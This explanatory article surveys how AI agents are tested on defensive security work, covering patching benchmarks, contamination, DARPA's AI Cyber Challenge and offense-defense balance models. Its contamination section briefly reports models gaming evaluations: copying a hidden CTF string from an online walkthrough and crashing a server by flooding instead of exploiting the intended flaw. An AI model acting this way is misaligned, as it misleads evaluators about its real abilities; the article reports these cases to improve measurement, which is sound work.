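# Measuring how well AI defends computer systems, apart from how well it attacks them

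## Defensive security work and how AI is tested on it

Defensive security is the work of protecting computer systems from people who want to read, alter or disable them. Defenders find and repair software flaws, choose safer settings, watch for attacks and investigate those that succeed. Large language models now do parts of this work, usually as agents, which use tools to run commands and to read and edit files until they finish or run out of time. Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Most security benchmarks have measured how well AI breaks into systems rather than how well it defends them. This imbalance matters for policy because governments would like to limit AI's use in attacks without holding back defenders, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that many of the same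 methods serve both attack and defense.

### The life of one flaw

A file server lets people download files from a shared folder. Suppose the folder is /home/user, and the server finds each file by adding the requested name to the folder's path. A request for report.txt leads to /home/user/report.txt. But on most operating systems "../" means "go up one folder", so a request for ../../etc/passwd leads to /etc/passwd, outside the shared folder, and the visitor receives the machine's list of user accounts. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this mistake path traversal.

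The server has a vulnerability, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as any weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its code that someone could exploit. This includes careless settings as well as careless code. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a category of mistake, in this case number 22, while a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies the public record of one known vulnerability, such as the one in this server.

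A developer, a hired tester, a criminal, or an AI agent working for any of them may find the flaw. To show that it is real, the finder writes a proof of concept (PoC), an input that demonstrates the problem, perhaps by fetching a harmless file from outside the folder. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to do harm or gain access. On the file server, changing one file name turns the PoC into an exploit. With errors in how a program handles memory, a PoC often only crashes the program, and turning that crash into control of the machine can take an expert a long time.

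Someone who finds the flaw and wants it fixed reports it privately to the developers, who write a patch, a change to the code meant to remove it. The first attempt can fail. MITRE gives the example of a filter that deletes only the first "../" in each request, so a request with an extra "../" still gets through. Another program checks only that the path begins with the permitted folder, so it accepts /safe_dir/../important.dat, which leads outside that folder. A more reliable patch resolves the path to its final form before checking where it leads.

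Even that fix repairs only one place. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of server to explain why defense is harder than attack. The program may build file paths in several handlers, the pieces of code that answer different kinds of request. An attacker needs only one unsafe handler, while the defender has to repair them all without switching off downloads, which are the server's purpose. Whoever checks the patch therefore has to replay the original exploit, try variants of it, and confirm that ordinary users can still get their files.

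Then every organization that runs the server has to install the patch. Until it does, attackers can read about the unpatched flaw in the public CVE record. Hardening, which means changing settings, permissions or architecture so that a system is harder to attack, can help in the meantime. The operator might run the server under an account with few privileges, confine it to a sandbox that restricts which files it can reach, or put a firewall in front that rejects suspicious requests. MITRE rates the firewall's effectiveness as moderate and the sandbox's as limited.

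Meanwhile, monitoring software records what the server does and raises an alert when a request resembles an attack. In a larger organization, the alerts go to a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors and investigates them. Many alerts turn out to be harmless. If this one signals a real attack, the team has to find out whether the intruder copied the file out of the network, what they did next, and what they left behind.

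### Six tasks and their correct answers

The story contains six kinds of defensive work, and benchmark designers need a definition of success for each.

| Task | On the file server | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Locate the handlers that build paths unsafely | Real flaws at the right places, with few false reports |
| Repair | Change the code | Exploits and their variants fail, and downloads still work |
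| Verify | Judge somebody's patch | Rejects the one-time filter, accepts any sound fix, even an unexpected one |
| Harden | Restrict the account, sandbox the program | Attacks fail or do less damage, and legitimate use continues |
| Triage | Sort the alerts | Real attacks go to an analyst, harmless events do not |
| Investigate | Reconstruct the break-in | An account of entry, actions and remains that agrees with the evidence |

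Attackers and defenders do the same work to find a flaw, such as an unsafe handler. Their work differs only afterwards, when an attacker writes an exploit and a defender writes a patch. A high score on finding flaws is therefore evidence about both attack and defense, and further evidence is needed to show defensive skill specifically.

A score for alert triage needs to count both missed attacks and false alarms. If ten alerts in a thousand are real attacks, a model that dismisses every alert is right 99% of the time but catches no attacks. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, lists the usual measures, which are the false positive rate (the share of harmless events that the model flags) and the F1 score. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks and R is the share of real attacks that the model flags. The model that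 dismisses every alert gets an F1 of zero.

Researchers have tested investigation in at least two ways. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) uses an old public competition, Boss of the SOC, in which contestants search the recorded logs of two incidents at an invented company, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. There are 31 scored questions, each with an official answer, and the model never attacks anything. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the real job, but its scores depend on AI judges. The agent receives a frozen copy of the disk of a compromised cloud machine, together with alerts, vulnerability scans and configuration checks. It writes reports on the intrusion, the vulnerabilities and the unsafe settings, plus a repair plan. Because there is no single correct text, security experts broke the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, and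 three AI models judge the reports against them.

### How a test is built

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines terms that most of the field would recognize. A task is one problem with defined inputs and criteria for success. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and runs its actions. The grader is the automatic check that decides whether an attempt passed. The resulting score measures the model and the harness together, though people loosely call it the model's score.

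*CWE-bench* has all these parts in plain view. Each of its 250 tasks is a real open-source program into which the researchers have inserted new vulnerabilities. The agent gets the code and a description of the system and its likely threats, but no hint of what is wrong, where, or how many places need repair. It has one hour and no internet access. At the end the grader computes

R = S × F

where S is 1 if the stored exploits no longer work and F is 1 if the program still passes its tests of ordinary function. Both have to be 1. An agent that secures the file server by disabling downloads has S = 1 and F = 0, and fails.

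Since the same agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave each agent four attempts per task. Pass@1 is the average share of single attempts that pass, and pass@4 is the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in four attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 138 tasks on all four attempts and another 44 on some of them, for a pass@4 of 72.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was a little less consistent, passing 132 tasks on all four attempts and another 66 on some, but its pass@4 was higher, at 79.2%. Which measure matters depends on how the patches are used. Four attempts help a defender only if there is some way to identify a sound patch, as the grader does in a benchmark. An agent working unsupervised needs to succeed consistently, and Anthropic calculates that one that succeeds 75% of the time will get three attempts out of three right only about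 42% of the time.

Budgets also affect results. Kassianik and colleagues ran attack and defense in one harness, changing only the tools, and then recalculated the scores as if each attempt had to stop at 80 cents. On Cybench, their attack benchmark of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a contestant proves success by recovering a hidden string, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 55.6% under the 80-cent cap and 74.4% with the full allowance of $2.10. The same cut lowered its score on the log investigation by less than three points. A different budget could therefore make a comparison of attack and defense look quite different. Hardware affects scores as well. Anthropic found a gap of six percentage points on a coding benchmark between its most and least generous computer setups. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated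 Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for such tests are only beginning to emerge.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its answer was in the model's training data or the model could access it during the test. Defensive benchmarks are very prone to contamination because developers publish their patches. A model that has read the official fix for a CVE can reproduce it without analyzing the vulnerability. *PatchBench* (2026), a study of AI patching agents, lists memorized security patches among its main warnings.

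Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by removing the logs. They gave each model the questions and earlier answers supplied in the full competition, but no tools or evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 74.8% of the points, compared with 93.9% with the logs, while Claude Fable 5 dropped from 88.4% to 19.9%. Some answers may be guessable, and the researchers ran the control only once, but Fable's 88.4% is clearly better evidence of investigative skill than Opus's 93.9%.

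CAISI separates answers leaked through training data from answers a model finds during the test. In CAISI's records, GPT-5 sometimes used internet access during capture-the-flag challenges to find a published walkthrough and copy the hidden string from it. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced that work, distinguish this from grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. On one exploit benchmark, at least 4.8% of recorded attempts succeeded by flooding the server until it crashed instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

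As precautions, *CWE-bench* uses newly inserted flaws, denies models internet access, rejects the published fix for the program's older CVE, and keeps 150 tasks private. The private tasks will become more useful as models train on the 100 public ones, because any gap between the two scores will begin to indicate memorization.

### Why attack tests came first

AI companies and government institutes began testing models on security to look for dangerous capabilities. They wanted to know before release whether a model could help someone break into systems, and a test of patching would have been irrelevant to that question. Bengio and colleagues describe tests of offensive ability as early warning. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) catalogues existing benchmarks for use in estimating risk, and treats tests of automated penetration as evidence of the possible scale and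 persistence of attacks.

Attack is also easier to score than defense, because a recovered string or a working exploit proves that an attack succeeded, while a patch doesn't by itself prove that it works. Benchmarks therefore cover attack more than defense. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tabulates leading results on eleven benchmarks. Seven cover attacks, capture-the-flag contests or proof-of-concept writing, two cover detection, and two cover patching. One of the patching benchmarks consists of ordinary software bugs.

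### Three questions that run together

People who cite these scores often confuse three questions: how good a model is at defense, whether anyone can measure that without also measuring attack skill, and whether progress in AI helps defenders more than attackers. In *CWE-bench*, the best agent repaired the inserted flaws in 67% of single attempts, which bears directly on the first question but is not enough to answer the other two.

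Measuring defense "without measuring offense" can mean that no attack material is used in scoring, or that none is used in building the benchmark either. The *CWE-bench* grader uses attack material because it runs stored exploits against every patch. The competition questions on recorded logs are scored against a list of answers, but somebody had to stage the attacks that filled the logs. Wang and colleagues likewise broke into real machines to produce their disk copies. It is hard to find a benchmark that deals with actual intrusions and uses no attack material at any stage.

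The other sense concerns whether the tested model needs to be able to attack. *CWE-bench* does not require an agent to write an exploit. The agent may still write one privately to check its patch, but doing so does not affect the final score. Claude Fable 5, which did so well on the logs, refused in all 117 of its attempts at the attack challenges and scored zero. This shows that a model that will not attack can still score high on defense, but not that it could do so without knowing how to attack. Zhuo and colleagues hold that defenders need that knowledge.

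AI progress favors defenders when it produces a differential gain for them, meaning an increase in capability that helps them more than it helps attackers. Evaluators can't establish this from a defensive score alone, however high, because attackers may have gained as much from the same model. They also can't subtract the attack score from the defense score when the tasks differ in difficulty and in how much harm a failure causes. The balance also depends partly on factors outside the models, which Bengio and colleagues expect to include who gets access, what research receives funding, and which standards apply to deployment. They give the example of critical industries, where defenders hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check them, while attackers can use whatever works.

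## Theoretical arguments about whether attack and defense can be separated

Attack and defense draw on many of the same skills, although a model could in principle be good at defense and bad at attack. An attacker scouting a company's network and a defender checking what the company has exposed to the internet both look for weak machines. Both write small programs to automate dull steps, often built around the same scanners. An intruder who wants to stay hidden and an analyst who hunts for intruders both need to know what the monitoring software records. Penetration testing, in which an agent tries to break into a network at the owner's request, involves the same work as a criminal break-in.

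Zhuo and colleagues base a policy on this overlap. They consider an attacker who wants money and has technical skill but is short of labor. Because this attacker can target anyone, agents that fail most of the time are still profitable as long as each attempt is cheap. They review the protections that developers add to models and argue that attackers can get around each one. Their objection to filtering training data matters most for measurement. They argue that many attacks come from reasoning about how a program behaves rather than from remembered exploits, so the ability will remain even if a developer deletes every exploit from the training data. If they are right, a model that understands a program well enough to repair it will often understand it well enough to break it. Developers can test this claim by training models to be weaker at offense.

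Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build their own hacking agents, confine them to cyber ranges (simulated networks for practice attacks) and log their every action. Defenders would turn the agents' discoveries into patches and regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned. They would also use the discoveries to help produce separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair, which developers could safely release. This last step seems to conflict with the argument about filtering. An agent that can diagnose an unfamiliar flaw presumably has the same reasoning ability that filtering supposedly can't remove. It may lack attack tools, and its developers may have trained it to refuse, but an attacker with a copy of the model can supply the tools and retrain it to stop refusing. The plan looks sounder for patches, because people can install them without gaining any new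 skill.

### Work with little use to an attacker

Attack and defense have less in common once someone has found a flaw. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that hiding malicious code in a running process is not much like finding that process and shutting it down. Installing patches, keeping a list of what software runs where, and sorting alerts resemble an attacker's work even less.

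These chores can decide whether an attack succeeds. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how staff at the credit agency Equifax patched their systems within days but missed one old application, because the company relied on employees to know what software each system ran. Intruders got in through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. An AI that built a software inventory from logs and network traffic could conceivably have revealed the forgotten application. Neither building that inventory nor testing whether a model can build it requires writing an exploit.

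Such tools still have some offensive use. An intruder already inside a network could use an inventory tool to choose the next target, and a model that predicts which alerts an analyst will dismiss could help an intruder avoid detection. But an attacker has to break in to get the logs, which the defender can access in full from the start.

Defenders' tasks are hard because there are so many of them. In a policy brief, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn writes that defenders have many tasks that are each easy but must be done reliably, and that a bad patch or a wrong setting can cause as much damage as an attack. Errors matter less to attackers, who depend more on novelty. Lohn therefore wants benchmarks to reward reliability over originality.

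### One flaw or all of them

Attackers need to succeed only once, as with the file server's unsafe handlers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), opens with this advantage. Arithmetic makes the advantage more exact.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an agent repairs each one with probability 0.9. If its failures are independent of each other, the chance that it closes all ten is

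0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or 35%. To have a 90% chance of closing all ten, it needs a success rate p for which p^10 = 0.9, which is about 0.99. The agent therefore has to cut its failures from one flaw in ten to about one in a hundred.

Attackers also have to get several things right. A thief may need to get in, gain higher privileges, move to another machine, find the data and copy it out. If each of these five steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has a 59% chance (0.9^5). Lohn's collection of nine common arguments for each side lists "attackers only need one success" under offense and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" under defense. Both are true, because an attacker has to complete every step of one campaign but can run many campaigns. At 59% each, two independent campaigns give an 83% chance of at least one success, and three give 93%. The gain from repeated campaigns is smaller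 if the first failure alerts the defenders or exposes the attacker's tools.

All these figures assume that each repair succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful for software. A model that misunderstands one kind of mistake may fail on every flaw of that kind. If a model with an average repair rate of 90% repairs either all ten flaws or none, its chance of closing them all is 90%. If it always leaves exactly one flaw open, its average is still 90%, but that chance is zero. Only a test that scores the whole program at once, as *CWE-bench* does, can distinguish these cases.

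The same arithmetic shows why equal scores do not mean equal advantage. Suppose the defender repairs each of the ten flaws with probability p, and the attacker can exploit each with the same probability. The attacker gets in through a given flaw if the defender has not repaired it and the attacker can exploit it, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The probability that the attacker gets in through at least one of the ten is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

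| Score per flaw, the same for both sides | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The attack and repair scores are equal in every row, yet the attacker's chance of success ranges from 9% to 94%. Anyone who measures both skills on the same vulnerabilities therefore has to consider how high the scores are, as well as the difference between them. The defender is in a bad position when both scores are 50% and a fairly good one when both are 99%.

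### What it could mean to favor defense

People who say that AI favors defense may mean that it will reduce the number of break-ins, the damage from each one, or the cost of staying safe. One of these can improve while another gets worse. In his policy brief, Lohn asks what would happen if AI made both attack and defense much cheaper. Defenders would save more, because they spend more, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often. Data thefts might become more common while long failures of critical systems became rarer. He concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favors defense.

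Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, get further by choosing one outcome and working it through. They define the offense-defense balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them, and ask how it changes when both sides invest more. For software, they count zero-days, meaning flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let a system contain N flaws, and let A and D be the attacker's and defender's efforts, in units that each find one flaw on average. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

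E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws the defender has missed.

With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker expects to find 0.9 zero-days. The expected number rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls back to 0.9 at nine and reaches zero at ten, where the defender has found every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs two units of effort against a defender who uses five, and ten units against a defender who uses nine.

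Better AI tools act like extra effort for both attackers and defenders, so in this model the same improvement could hurt the owners of software that nobody has searched carefully for vulnerabilities and help the owners of software that has almost none left. A result from one kind of software would not apply to the other.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that the flaws found by automated tools might overlap more than those found by people, which would favor the defender, since a flaw that both sides have found is no longer a zero-day. In Lohn's example, a strong defensive agent identifies and blocks a million techniques, and a weak offensive agent comes up with only a thousand. If the defender has missed even one of those thousand, the attacker has a way in. Suppose the million are 99.9% of all techniques that exist and the attacker's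 thousand are a random sample. The chance that at least one is unblocked is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. But if the stronger agent always finds everything the weaker one finds, the chance is zero. Benchmarks that report only how many flaws each model finds don't show how much the models' findings overlap. Evaluators could show this by publishing which flaws each model found.

### New flaws and slow repairs

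In the model, the stock of flaws is also fixed, which suits a finished program better than one that its developers change every week. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to come out well ahead only if they can find most flaws faster than developers introduce new ones. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) replaces the fixed stock with one that keeps refilling, and sends every discovery into a repair queue of limited capacity. Overloaded staff get worse at deciding what to fix first, attackers get working exploits sooner and sooner, and the backlog makes break-ins more likely to start and to spread between connected systems. In this model, finding flaws faster protects an organization only if it also repairs more of them, chooses better which to repair, or connects fewer systems to each other.

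Sometimes discovery is the slow part instead. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attackers' activity grows while flaws remain open, and defenders can contain it only if discovery and patching both outpace that growth. Defenders with a fixed budget do best by balancing the two. In one numerical example, AI speeds up patching, discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits grows without limit. Together, the two models suggest that if a benchmark shows AI can write patches twice as fast, defenders benefit only to the extent that writing patches was slowing them down.

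Most organizations are slow to install security updates, according to Murphy and Stone. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, says that 96.9% of the zero-day issues it found were fixed before its disclosure deadline. Yet a British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. WannaCry, an attack that locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, began two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. Murphy and Stone call the slow majority "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that they have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were too scarce to bother with them. If AI makes attacks cheap, that protection disappears. Companies that never make the investment would gain little from the end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve that favors defenders.

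*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the race between patching and exploitation. In one scenario, software can write both exploits and patches instantly, but people still have to install the patches. According to CSET's summary of the modeling, this left 30% more systems exposed after a hundred days than without the new technology. Making patch adoption five times faster cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about a quarter. The model is simple and predates today's agents, but it shows how an equal gain in skill for both sides can leave defenders worse off.

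Defenders have advantages that these models mostly leave out. They see their own code before anyone else does. Google, for example, used AI to find a bug in the database program SQLite and had it fixed before the faulty version reached users. Lohn adds that defenders can run large models on their own machines, while an intruder inside the network must use a small model or send data out and risk discovery. This advantage helps little with open-source software, which attackers can download and search in private.

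Defenders also decide how their systems work. They can lock an account after several wrong passwords, require a person to approve mass deletions, or keep a manual mode for emergencies. They can also use components mathematically proven immune to certain attacks, which leaves fewer flaws for either side to find. Such choices could benefit defenders even if AI improved equally at attack and repair, so a benchmark of those two skills would not measure this benefit.

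### Giving defenders access first

If attack and defense skills are hard to separate inside a model, a developer can try to control who uses them so that defenders benefit more than attackers. This is called differential access. For weak models, it may mean encouraging everyone to use them. For stronger ones, a developer might give major software suppliers full access, vetted researchers a version that writes proofs of concept but won't plan attacks, and the public a version with stricter limits. Only a handful of organizations would get access to the most dangerous models.

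*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which users must verify their identity before doing potentially high-risk security work, and some teams can use more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI has said it is expanding the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. A completely closed program would carry less risk of misuse, but it would help fewer people and let one company choose who benefits.

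Developers need separate measurements of attack and defense to design such schemes well. If they set restrictions only by a model's highest attack score, they will treat two models with the same score alike even if one is far better at repair. They also need to know which defensive tasks a model does well, because a hospital with a small security team may gain more from reliable alert sorting than from an agent that finds new flaws. For each group of users, they have to compare the defensive benefit with the harm if someone misused the model or lost control of an account.

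### How long should the head start be?

Early access gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first, and Mozilla reportedly fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities before the public release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long such a head start should last.

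The paper treats the release of a new AI model as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. The AI lab moves first by choosing a window W, the number of weeks during which defenders have the new model while attackers have only the previous one. If W is zero, everyone gets the model at the same time. The lab can also impose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides.

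A defender and an attacker then compete over one or more flaws for 48 weeks, each attempting one step a week. The attacker has to discover a flaw and write an exploit, and can then use it every week. The defender has to discover the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping the patch also helps the attacker, who can now compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Once a patch is out, the share of protected machines rises by about 11 percentage points a week, until all are protected after nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues took this rate from the software industry's average repair time of about 63 days. Each week of exploitation does damage in proportion to the share of machines still unprotected.

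The lab chooses the window that maximizes

U(W) = u(W) − c × W

where u(W) is the defender's welfare, meaning the damage counted as a negative number, less a small charge for each action the defender takes. The constant c is what each week of delay costs the lab.

Five probabilities describe a model's abilities. Each is the chance that a step succeeds in a given week.

| Step | Who uses it | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
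|---|---|---|---|
| Discover a flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Derive an exploit from a patch | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with probability k of succeeding each week takes 1/k weeks on average. For a single flaw, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or 7 weeks, to get a working exploit. A defender with the same model needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 weeks, plus one week to ship, or 10 weeks in total. The attacker is ready first on average, even though the defender is at least as good at every step. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker's average rises to about 12 weeks, and the defender is usually ready first.

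The full game gives the same result. When both sides switched from GPT-4o, the weakest model considered, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When only the defender had Mythos Preview, welfare improved to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from being more capable than attackers and gain little when both sides improve together. In a game with two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. When they repeated the calculation for four successive model releases, varying the probabilities at random, early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

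The analysis supports some head start more strongly than it supports 168 days in particular. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is only 84 days. There are no public data on how much a lab loses from a delay, so the researchers chose a value from the range in which an intermediate window is best.

The defender's longer list of steps, which Landolt and colleagues blame for its lack of progress, does not fully explain the result. With their probabilities for GPT-4o, the defender needs about 35 weeks on average and the attacker about 39, even though the defender has more steps. The order reversed with Mythos Preview because exploit writing improved more than sixfold between the two models, while patch writing improved less than fourfold. If a future model improved mainly at writing and testing patches, a simultaneous release might look much better.

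The source of the probabilities therefore matters. The researchers gave benchmark results to five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, and averaged their estimates instead of measuring the probabilities directly. The attack evidence came from security benchmarks, but the three benchmarks listed as defensive, including SWE-bench, test whether an AI can fix ordinary software bugs or write tests for them. Yet a sensitivity analysis found that the defender's welfare was most affected by patch writing and patch testing, the abilities for which the model had the least relevant evidence.

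It also assumes that a lab can tell attackers from defenders and that neither has another source of equally good models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the benefits go to defenders who can obtain, afford and operate the best systems, and that a supplier or government can withdraw access. Attackers may turn to a model whose weights anyone can download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore proposes that labs check whom a delay would hold back. Even if a benchmark showed that an open model matches a closed one, labs would still need to estimate how much harm would come from attackers who depend on easy public access, how long defenders would take to find a legal substitute, and how long they would take to turn access into working protection on their systems.

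## Controlled tests of finding and repairing vulnerabilities

From 2023 to 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, the largest early test of how well AI finds and repairs flaws in real software. Later benchmarks differ in what information they give the AI at the start, where the flaws come from and which kinds of flaw they include. These differences can change a score by tens of percentage points.

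### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that combines language models with older security tools and works without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the final in *SoK*, using the organizers' records. Some of them had built competing systems and others had helped run the contest, which gave them unusually good access but also a stake in how the contest was perceived.

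Each system ran for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. It worked on 48 scored challenges drawn from 24 open-source programs in C and Java, such as the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. In 16 challenges it had to search the whole program, and in the other 32 it had to search only a recent change to the code. The organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities. They wrote most by hand, imitating past flaws, so that a model could not simply recall a published fix.

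Systems could earn points in four ways.

| Submission | Most points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program | 2 | The organizers can reproduce it |
| A patch | 6 | It stops every such input that any team or the organizers have for that flaw, and the program passes its tests |
| A verdict on a bug report | 1 | The verdict is right |
| A bundle that links these items for one flaw | 7 | Every link is right; otherwise the team loses the points |

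Andrew Carney, the program's manager, stated the scoring principle in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*: "Patching is worth more than finding." Inputs, patches and verdicts earned fewer points the later they were submitted, falling to half at the deadline. Linking an input to a patch earned half of their combined points, so a team that immediately found, patched and linked a flaw earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, while a team that only found it earned two.

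To discourage guessing, the organizers multiplied each challenge's points by

1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. At r = 0.9 a team loses almost nothing, and at r = 0.5 about 6%. Even this mild penalty affected the ranking. The security company Theori lost 16.3 points and dropped from second place to third.

At the semifinal in August 2024, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had triggered itself. Zhang and colleagues report that this rule put systems that were better at repair than at discovery at a disadvantage, so the organizers dropped it for the final and tested every patch against all the teams' inputs.

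According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal, DARPA (2024) had counted 22 found and 15 patched, which is 37% and 25% of the 59 planted there. The average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. The two rounds used different programs, budgets and rules as well as different models, so better AI can't explain all of the improvement. All these figures also count a flaw as found or patched if any one team managed it. (DARPA first gave the number planted in the final as 70, and some early accounts therefore have lower percentages.)

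The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 such flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. After the final, DARPA paid the finalists to keep working on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, which Carney defines as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, not just a repaired flaw. Since the teams spent $359,000 in total, the average implies about 2,360 successful submissions, presumably with many duplicates, because one system produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. The winner's accounts give a more useful estimate of the cost of a repair. Team Atlanta spent about $103,300 and earned 171 points for patches, at no more than six points each,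 so it had at least 29 successful patches and spent at most about $3,600 on each, including the cost of finding the flaws and of failed attempts.

### What the contest scores measured

Reliability decided much of the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of the final's seven phases, and Theori's stopped after the fourth. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, earned the second-highest score for triggering flaws (70.1 points) but only 14.2 for patches, because of a bug in the software that submitted its patches. Its AI could both break and repair programs, so those two scores are misleading as measures of attack and repair skill.

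To see how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues later ran simpler tools on them under easy conditions. A fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 without any language model. Claude Code, a general coding agent, correctly patched 33 when given the crashing input, though it was running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by then. A system that applied only such standard techniques and didn't break down would have finished in the top three.

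The best evidence of what language models added comes from 22 planted flaws that the contestants found and the fuzzer missed. Some of these lay behind checks that random changes rarely get past, such as whether the input is a valid compressed file or follows a complicated document format. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models' ability to read the code and work out what a valid input had to look like, which is equally useful to an attacker.

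A year after the contest, *PatchBench* tested the top three systems on new repair tasks, with newer models inside them, and all three did worse than a general coding agent. That agent, OpenAI's Codex, solved 59.2% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same model, Trail of Bits' system solved 42.7% and Theori's 29.6%. Team Atlanta's solved 48.4%, even though it could spend up to $20 a task and the general agents only $5. *PatchBench* attributes part of the gap to fixed procedures that had once made up for weak models, such as a component that could change only one function at a time. In Trail of Bits' system, the part that looks up relevant code failed on 23.5% of the tasks, so the system produced no patch for them. A specialized security system's low score may therefore be a poor measure of the model it uses.

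### How CWE-bench works

The contest favored flaws that cause a detectable failure, such as a crash, when a program runs, because the organizers needed to confirm automatically that a team had found one. Many serious flaws cause no such failure. For example, a web service that doesn't check whether a user may read a file will send the file without crashing.

*CWE-bench*, by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, has 250 tasks in eight programming languages. They include broken logins, unchecked certificates and leaked secrets as well as memory errors. The tasks span 185 weakness types, only about a fifth of the 956 active entries in the public CWE catalogue.

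For each task, the researchers inserted vulnerabilities of one type into a program, sometimes in several places. They wrote exploits that worked on the altered program and tests of its normal behavior. They kept the task only if their own reference patch passed all the checks and the unrepaired program failed. Panels of AI agents also examined sample patches, and a person reviewed each case where a panel disagreed with the automatic checks. Based on these reviews, the researchers added attacks that catch incomplete repairs and removed checks that only the reference patch could have passed. The panels' judgments do not affect the final score.

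The agent gets no hint about the weakness. It passes only if R = S × F equals 1, where S is 1 if all the exploits fail and F is 1 if all the normal functions work. If an agent repairs nine of the file server's ten unsafe handlers but a stored exploit uses the tenth, S is 0 and the agent scores the same as if it had done nothing.

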